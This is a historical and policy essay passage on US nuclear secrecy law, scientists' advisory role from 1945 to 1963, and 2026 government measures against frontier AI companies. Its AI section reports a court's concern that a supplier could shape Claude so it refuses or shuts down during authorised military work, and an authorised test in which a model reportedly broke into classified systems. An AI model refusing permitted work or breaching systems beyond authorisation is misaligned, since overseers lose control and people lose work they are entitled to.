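The AEC refused to approve the book in February 1948, and it came out late that year without the details of bomb design. Hardly anyone noticed it. Robert Vought, a co-author, soon had to explain his part in it at a hearing on his security clearance.

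The group may have proved its scientific point, since it described implosion without access to the project. Parsons suspected that its members had picked up hints by trying out guesses on friends from Los Alamos, and nobody can rule that out. But they never tested the law. In the first half of 1946 the War Department had no clear power to stop them from publishing. They ran into difficulty because they asked for permission, and Wellerstein thinks they would have faced no sanction if they had published without it.

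### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

For the next thirty years few people tried to publish anything that might be Restricted Data. In the 1970s some students, including John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton, tried to show they could design atomic bombs from open sources, but they all agreed to censor themselves. In 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to censor themselves.

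They had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents. He read encyclopedia articles, talked to physicists, and worked out an account of the design that he believed the public needed in order to judge nuclear policy. On 27 February the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details.

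Like the Pennsylvania group, the magazine had given the government a chance to intervene. Judge Robert Warren recounted the events in his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). On 1 March the department's lawyer telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day an official offered to help rewrite the secret parts. On 7 March the magazine answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

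A prior restraint is an order that stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Goodale had been on the winning side. When the new case began, he thought the magazine had good arguments but might do better not to press them in front of conservative courts.

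Hans Bethe, whose own article the AEC had once cut, gave sworn evidence for the government that the design ideas in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and that he didn't believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them. The Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had campaigned in 1945 on the claim that there was "no secret to be kept", urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to press freedom and to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

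On 26 March Warren gave the two sides a few hours to consider mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists under a lawyer or retired judge. They didn't agree, and he issued the injunction. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, and that only a country with a large, sophisticated industry could use the article. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop a hydrogen bomb faster. As an example, he cited French physicists who left an apparently elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction in the late 1930s, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

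Warren also compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that. Wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could correct. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because it concerned historical documents, and because this time Congress had passed a specific law. He held that "communicates" included publishing in a magazine, a reading Goodale had disputed three days earlier. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

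Two government reports on hydrogen weapons were then found on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where they had been for several years because someone had declassified them by mistake. The government agreed that one of them revealed all three ideas it had called the essential secret of the bomb. Newspapers and magazines were also printing guesses at the secret. The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he refused on 15 June in a second ruling under the same name (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). He held that a clerical error didn't put the reports in the public domain and that the press articles were too vague to count. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether foreign agents had read the reports.

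In September a newspaper called the *Madison Press Connection* printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much the same information. The government had nothing left to protect and abandoned the case. According to Wellerstein, the appeal judges had already doubted that work drawn from readily available sources could be secret, but they never ruled on the question. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) lists the case as "Dismissed" on 1 October. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

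The constitutional question is still open. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, writes that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent, while the House committee called its value as precedent unclear. The committee's view seems safer, because Warren was a trial judge issuing a preliminary order that no higher court reviewed, and he never directly addressed whether information can be born secret. Another judge could use his reasoning but would not have to follow it.

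### Is the doctrine defensible?

The best case for the doctrine rests on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, Bethe thought the basic idea of the atomic bomb involved no real secrets, but said of the hydrogen bomb that "this time we have a real secret to protect". In 1979, by Warren's count twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one. If a private researcher discovered the secret, a government that first had to classify the work might act too late. The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that the doctrine was as vital as ever, because more countries and perhaps terrorists were seeking weapons.

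But ignorance of the design was probably not the main obstacle for other countries. The law review article that the House committee reprinted argued that they had more trouble getting skilled scientists, expensive plants, and plutonium or enriched uranium. Franck's committee had taken a similar view in 1945, when it proposed to control the bomb through its materials. Secrecy may still delay other countries, and Warren was right that delay can matter. He formally found that publication would do the country direct, immediate and irreparable damage. But the law review article objected that he relied on what Morland's article "could" do for another country's programme, rather than on damage that would "surely" follow.

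The definition also covers more than bomb designs. The same law review article pointed out that a discovery that made reactors safer, evidence that they were unsafe, or a study of cancer among nuclear workers could count as data "concerning" weapons or the production of energy. The government could reply that it had never applied the law to such things. But someone deciding whether to publish cannot see a list of what is forbidden and has to rely on the government's continued restraint.

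Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He may have been right about the inner workings of a hydrogen bomb, but policy and technical detail aren't always easy to separate. When residents of Hawaii tried to make the Navy study the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at Pearl Harbor, a court turned them down because the study would conflict with the rules on Restricted Data. In April 1979 four scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory asked Senator John Glenn to investigate whether the government had itself released secrets in the *Progressive* case. Officials classified their letter and released it eleven months later, the day before a congressional hearing.

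The scientists' complaint had some substance. To win the injunction, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had sworn in public that Morland described the basic principles of the weapon correctly. Bradbury had warned about this in 1946. Without that confirmation, a reader in another country might have dismissed Morland as another amateur.

Critics mocked the law from early on. Quist quotes two who compared the country to a tribe that owns an image of the god of war and fears that someone will copy it. The tribe builds a temple around the image, purifies the attendants, and forbids them to look at the whole of it or speak of what they have seen. Wellerstein thinks the one attempt to use the Act's broadest powers exposed its "shaky legal foundations".

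Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, proposed to the House committee a modest exemption for anything the public already knew, whatever the source. He said nobody could take something public and have it "rebottled as a secret". The government could still have protected a design that really was unknown. But the exemption would not have settled what to do about a physicist who is the first to think of such a design, which is the hardest case for either side.

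The Energy Department wanted no major changes to the law. Its officials told the committee that the law had served as "an effective legal mechanism", even though the article was by then in print. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, one of the department's lawyers, whether the government's key weapon was the threat of using the law more than the law itself. "That may very well be true," Fygi said, "in this case as in other cases."

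## How much influence did scientists keep after the war?

Under the 1946 Act, scientists needed a government clearance to argue about atomic weapons with full knowledge of the facts. For several years the leading physicists hardly felt restricted by this, because officials kept asking for their advice. They could influence decisions through that advice but had no authority to make them. Oppenheimer probably had more influence than any other scientist in those years, and he lost his clearance in 1954 partly because of advice he had given.

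### Oppenheimer's plan for international control

In January 1946 Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy on international control. Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy sat on it. The committee gave the main work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had not yet moved to the AEC. Three of the five were company executives, and Oppenheimer was the only physicist. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the others followed his lead.

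Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) spent seven weeks as consultants on the international control of atomic energy, with unlimited access to the project's secrets. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they went further than Franck's committee, which had relied on inspectors. They doubted that inspectors could do the job while countries ran their own plants. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the intentions of the people running it. They traced the difficulty to rivalry between nations, which no police force could keep up with.

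The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium and thorium mines and run the plants itself. This would make inspection much easier, because any mine the Authority didn't run would be illegal. Inspectors would only have to find it, not work out what its owners meant to do with the ore. The Authority would also do its own research, because people who only policed the field would not know enough to recognise misuse.

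The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the ore, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning them into a weapon. Countries could do almost everything else under licence, including medical research, small reactors and some power stations. The power stations would burn fuel diluted to make it unsuitable for bombs, a safeguard that Franck's committee had also suggested. The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous would move as the technology changed.

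The United States would hand over its secrets in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival one of the five years it would otherwise need. The consultants accepted that risk. In their closing section of *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, reprinted separately as Oppenheimer (1946), they predicted that once the plan was working fully "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

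The Acheson-Lilienthal Report came closer than any other official proposal to what the dissenting scientists of 1945 had wanted, and even Groves signed the letter recommending it. But Byrnes published it only as a basis for discussion, and it left open when the United States would stop making bombs.

### What Baruch changed

That March, Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position at the United Nations. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) suggests that the administration wanted someone senators would trust with the country's secrets. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a plan others had written. He asked the consultants and Acheson's committee to stay on, but they declined, partly so they could oppose him openly if they disagreed. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, was against keeping the consultants because he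 thought scientists carried the inflexibility of their science into politics.

Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments. Any country that broke the agreement would face "immediate and certain" penalties, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The consultants and Acheson's committee had unanimously opposed this. They saw their plan as a warning system. If a country seized one of the Authority's plants, it would need about a year to make enough bombs to matter, and other countries could go to war with conventional weapons in the meantime. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months.

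Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: governments would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then discuss how to check on one another. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. On 30 December the commission voted ten to nothing for Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a news report from the UN (Kihss, 1946). The Security Council never acted on them. The talks continued until November 1949, two months after Truman had announced the first Soviet atomic test.

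Baruch's critics have a point about his demand to remove the veto on penalties. The ultimate penalty was war, and a voting rule could hardly make it easier to wage war against a great power. The demand also gave Gromyko something simple to refuse. But the consultants' version would probably have failed too. According to the Department of Energy, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides in October 1946 that his government wanted to follow its own policies without outside control. Such a government was unlikely to let an international staff run its uranium mines. The scientists lost control of their plan within days of finishing it, but that was probably not why it failed.

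### Advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test revived an old idea, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". An atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Tritium, a much scarcer form of hydrogen, would probably have to ignite first. Deuterium cost cents per gram, while the material for atomic bombs cost hundreds of dollars per gram. Adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

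Galison and Bernstein (1989) show in *In Any Light* that most of the main figures in the debate over the Super changed sides, some more than once, though many accounts divide the physicists into a camp for it and a camp against it. The Scientific Panel recommended research on the Super in June 1945. Later that year three of its members, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, turned against it on moral grounds. By 1947 Fermi was urging work on it again, and Oppenheimer and Conant supported the AEC's modest research until September 1949. Teller was the most consistent. He had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the Super was possible, scientists could delay it by some years but not prevent it.

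In October 1949 the AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October (Seaborg was in Europe), and all eight opposed such a programme. They did not oppose atomic weapons as such. The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the AEC to study new plants at high priority and to work harder on battlefield bombs. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years and expected it to devastate hundreds of square miles.

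They gave their reasons in two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed the majority annex. They wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that the United States could set an example of limiting war by not developing the Super.

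Fermi and Rabi signed the minority annex and used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they attached the condition that the President invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could perfect the weapon without testing it, and existing instruments would very probably detect a test.

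The majority's argument about retaliation was good, because the AEC's studies suggested that by 1956 building Supers might not let the United States do much more damage than building more atomic bombs would. The majority was less convincing about the Soviet Union. Its members thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have a Super within a decade, but the Russians tested a bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Fermi and Rabi's proposal seems better, because it relied on something physicists could measure and left the United States free to respond to a Soviet test. However, it could not have stopped Soviet scientists from preparing in secret.

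Oppenheimer and Fermi told the government that the Super was too immoral to build, four years after serving on the Scientific Panel, which had disclaimed any special competence in political and military questions. *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952), the members' own account of their job, quotes the law under which the GAC advised on "scientific and technical matters". In advising on the Super, the members partly respected that limit by keeping their policy recommendations out of the main report. They also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for the President to explain the choice to the public. The Scientific Panel had made no such request about the atomic bomb.

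### Truman decides

The five AEC commissioners were divided too. In a memorandum to Truman that November, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) passed on their views and the GAC's and acknowledged that the decision was the President's.

| Advisers | Build the Super? | What next? |
|---|---|---|
| GAC majority (six members) | No, without conditions | Announce the decision and explain it |
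| GAC minority (Fermi and Rabi) | No, if the Soviet Union also pledges not to | Invite all nations to join the pledge |
| Commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Not at this time | Announce the decision; Smyth also wanted new talks on control |
| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Yes, if secret talks with Moscow fail and the Defense Department agrees | Announce the programme |

Gordon Dean argued that renouncing the weapon would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Henry Smyth, the physicist who had written the government's 1945 account of the project, replied in effect that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The commissioners also warned that a crash programme would need scientists' support, which they might withhold unless their leaders agreed with the policy. This need for their support gave scientists their best bargaining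 position since the war, but it depended on their staying united.

Scientists lobbied over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", but none sat on the committee that gave Truman his final advice. Lawrence, Teller and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez campaigned hard for it, and the Atomic Energy commissioners told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries" for it. Senator McMahon, whose first bill in 1945 had been very close to what the scientists wanted, also pressed for a crash programme. Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that he had little real doubt about what he would have to do. The committee had three members: Acheson, Lilienthal and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

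On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, 1950, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). His letter to Lilienthal the same day was narrower (summarised in Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). In it, he told the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department.

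The GAC presented its full case to the AEC, and the commissioners passed it to the President, whom Szilard's petition had never reached. Truman then chose other advice, as he was entitled to do. The GAC's members accepted his decision and helped carry out the hydrogen bomb programme. Calculations made the original design look hopeless, but new inventions made the bomb seem feasible again. In spring 1951 Oppenheimer then called a meeting in Princeton, where Teller, Bethe, Fermi and others agreed on a plan of work. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952.

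### How advice became evidence

Oppenheimer left the GAC in 1952 and stayed on as a consultant to the AEC. In April 1953 President Eisenhower ordered agencies to review any employee with substantial "derogatory information" on file, and Oppenheimer had a thick file. Lewis Strauss, who had wanted the Super, became chairman of the AEC in July. In November William Borden, until recently the chief of staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower told officials to put "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets until they had reviewed the case.

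The charges came on 23 December in a letter from Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves in 1945 and was now the AEC's general manager. Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war. But Nichols also listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and alleged that he had continued to oppose it after Truman's decision and discouraged others from working on it.

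*Oppenheimer Replies* (Oppenheimer, 1954), dated 4 March, gives an account of his life. Oppenheimer agreed that he had given money to the Spanish Republican cause through Communist channels and that his wife and brother had once been party members, but he denied ever having joined. The most damaging item was a conversation in early 1943, when his friend Haakon Chevalier told him that an acquaintance had talked of passing technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer rejected the idea at once, but he took months to report it and at first left out Chevalier's name and his own.

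Oppenheimer wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission had asked its General Advisory Committee about the hydrogen bomb, and that the committee's members had a duty to answer. He said that he had never urged anyone not to work on the weapon, and that the committee never again questioned the policy of developing it after January 1950.

Nichols suspended Oppenheimer's clearance before the hearing, in the same letter that set out the charges. This stopped secret papers from reaching him and, as the AEC confirmed in a statement printed with his reply, automatically made him unavailable for the government's Science Advisory Committee, a separate body. The suspension shut him out of every secret discussion in the government at once. The AEC could have stopped consulting him by letting his contract run out in June 1954, but that would have left him with a clearance that other agencies could use.

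A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances and had to leave the room when secret matters came up. The AEC's lawyer, Roger Robb, could question Oppenheimer from documents that Oppenheimer had not been allowed to see beforehand. The FBI was listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Under questioning, Oppenheimer admitted that he had told a security officer an invented story about the approach through Chevalier.

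Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. By July he regretted it. According to *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, the source notes to historian Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Teller wrote to Strauss that he had wrongly implied that the "opinion of a man can make him a security risk". Strauss and Robb talked him out of publishing an explanation.

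The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but on 27 May it voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC upheld the decision by four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract ended. Ward Evans, a chemist and the only scientist on the board, voted for Oppenheimer, as did Smyth, the only scientist on the AEC.

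Thomas Murray, one of the four commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer, wrote a separate opinion that called him disloyal. The other three based their decision on defects of character and on his associations, and stated that he had been entitled to his opinion about the Super. Their stated reasons deserve some weight, because Oppenheimer had lied to a security officer about a possible approach by spies, and a strict official could have refused him a clearance for that alone. But the government had known about the lie for years, and the AEC had most of the same material when it cleared him in 1947. The main change since then was that he had given unwelcome advice.

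Twenty-seven physicists at the University of Illinois said in a statement printed with Oppenheimer's letter that if people could lose their standing for advice that later became unpopular, able scientists would refuse advisory posts, and those who accepted would not give their honest opinions. An adviser in 1949 could not have known which answer would count against him in 1954, under a different President and a different chairman.

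On 16 December 2022, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the AEC's decision against Oppenheimer. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules, and cited historical evidence that its leaders had cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting him in public debates over weapons policy. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance. Oppenheimer had died in 1967 without regaining his clearance.

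### Science advice and the test ban

Scientists still had influence after the Oppenheimer case, and within four years some of them had more regular access to the President than Oppenheimer had ever had. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Rabi, who had signed the minority annex and testified for Oppenheimer, urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser. Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of MIT, and moved the Science Advisory Committee, on which Oppenheimer had lost his place, into the White House.

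Its members soon took up the issue of nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and scientists outside the government had begun to warn about the health risks of testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St. Louis, scientists and volunteers collected children's baby teeth and showed that they contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. This work required no security clearance and, like the campaign against the May–Johnson bill, used evidence that anybody could read.

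Inside the government, the quarrel over a test ban was about whether the Soviet Union could cheat. In 1957 Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that more tests would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout, which made him hesitate for a while. The following spring Killian's committee advised him that a ban would on balance favour the United States. That summer Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations that could detect all but small explosions. Teller and his allies answered that a country could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a huge cavity.

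The treaty that American, British and Soviet ministers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 reflects that argument quite closely. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections each would accept. Teller testified against it, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

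The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is good evidence that scientists could still shape policy. Without their work on fallout there would have been much less public pressure for a ban, and without their work on detecting tests Kennedy would have found it hard to reassure the Senate. But Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the decision, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Kennedy won over his generals by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

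The scientists in the White House also served only as long as a President wanted them. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished their committee after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system.

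## Which of these powers has the US government used on AI companies?

The Manhattan Project's scientists worked with public money, under contracts that gave the government their inventions. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, raised most of their money privately. At the start of 2026, the American laboratories still owned what they built and decided how customers could use their models, when to release them and what research to publish. That year the US government contested nearly all of these powers, but not the ownership, mostly using laws Congress had written for other purposes.

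### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused two days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from a later court opinion.

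Pentagon officials said Anthropic started with 25 pages of restrictions and came down to two. According to The Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of an August New York Times article, Hegseth argued that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, and that such decisions belong to government officials. That is a good argument against letting a company direct military policy, but a weaker one against letting it sell on conditions, because a buyer who dislikes the conditions can go elsewhere. Hegseth could have ended the contract without taking further action.

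On 27 February, Trump announced on social media that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do commercial business with it. He gave his own department six months to switch. Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that a few hours later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

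OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted much of what it had refused Anthropic. But Duffy points out that OpenAI can enforce these limits only by ending the contract, and Anthropic had also assumed it was free to leave.

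Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its two limits. This 1950 law lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other work. The threat might not have worked, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier turn down such an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were among those terms. It was also hard to reconcile with the supply-chain label, since the government would have been treating Claude as essential while calling it too risky to buy. Hegseth chose the label over the Act. The government had already used the Act on AI companies in a milder way, through President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump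 revoked that order in January 2025.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth applied the supply-chain label under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Congress had designed both laws with foreign suppliers such as the Chinese company Huawei in mind. The Pentagon had never publicly used the older one, a defence procurement law, against any company. The government had publicly used the newer one, a 2018 law, only once, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties. In Duffy's reading, neither law let Hegseth tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

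| Measure | Legal basis | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on federal use | Trump's directive | Judge Rita Lin blocked it in August |
| Ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Hegseth's directive | Judge Lin blocked it in August |
| First supply-chain label | Defence procurement law (Title 10, section 3252) | Judge Lin struck it down in August |
| Second supply-chain label | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

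Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products.

The appeals court in Washington took nearly the opposite view. It rejected the claim of retaliation by two votes to one and found the label reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. He also suggested that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. The majority treated a supplier's power to alter its product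 as a security risk, even though the dispute had begun over the wording of a contract. Duffy had expected the 2018 law to require 30 days' notice, but the court upheld Hegseth's 3 March determination even though Anthropic learned of it by email the day after he made it.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling lets other agencies buy Claude and contractors use it in their other business. Anthropic said in September that it was considering further appeals. The company estimates its losses from the label in the billions of dollars.

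The government has enforced the exclusion unevenly. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September, or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by", pending the litigation. Pentagon officials said the military had replaced Claude in nearly all the systems that once used it. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and eavesdropping for the Pentagon, kept using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. One recently departed official said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". It is hard to believe that the government saw Anthropic simply as a danger to its systems while it relied on Anthropic's model to protect them.

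### Who decides when a model comes out?

In his first year back in office, Trump left decisions about releasing models to AI companies. In May 2026 he abandoned a draft executive order that would have required them to submit models for a safety review, after advisers told him its 90-day requirement would help Chinese competitors. In June he signed a less strict order. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

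On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The New York Times described the action as a ban on access for foreigners, including some of the engineers who had built the technology. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even inside the United States. A company that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to withdraw the product from everyone, which may be why a ban on foreigners led to a full withdrawal. According to defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, the limits also applied to Americans abroad.

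The reasons for the order are less certain than the order itself. Government specialists had been testing Mythos since April. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that the model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Tom's Hardware traces this account to a report in *The Economist*. The reporter later clarified that the break-in was part of an authorised internal test, in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. Unofficial sources also said that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to fix the problem and temporarily disable the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, after the government lifted its restrictions without a public explanation.

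If the story of the refused request is true, a laboratory that received a "voluntary" request after June knew that the government could follow it on short notice with an order that would stop sales. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model when the government asked it to, Lawfare reports. In August officials told executives from the largest laboratories that the government would review new models to make sure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempted open models, whose code users can adapt, including many Chinese ones. An executive at one company said this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

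The best-known federal testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises the unit's partnerships with the laboratories, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report from June that the White House was reining it in. In December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei named none of the models and likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Lawfare called the June framework a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can't check how often the government has refused a release. As of early November, the administration wouldn't release any information about the framework, according to The Information.

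### The request to pause code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that should take too long for anyone to solve. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards that the government wants everyone to adopt before quantum computers can break the old ones.

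The two companies said they had promptly told the government about the findings and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

The government had issued its own warnings on 2 December, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) quotes two that are hard to reconcile. In a notice of its own, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a joint statement, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat.

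The joint statement did not mention any request to stop research. That claim comes from unnamed sources in news reports, which *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) puts in order. The Information wrote that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend this work, and Axios and Reuters added more detail on 6 December.

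VandeHei reported in Axios that the laboratories had been telling the government since the summer that their progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the laboratories to pause, but VandeHei said it was unclear whether all of them had. Two sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

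Those sources also described rules that the NSA was considering and had already shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption.

The companies' statement suggests they had already begun to do the last of these. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply.

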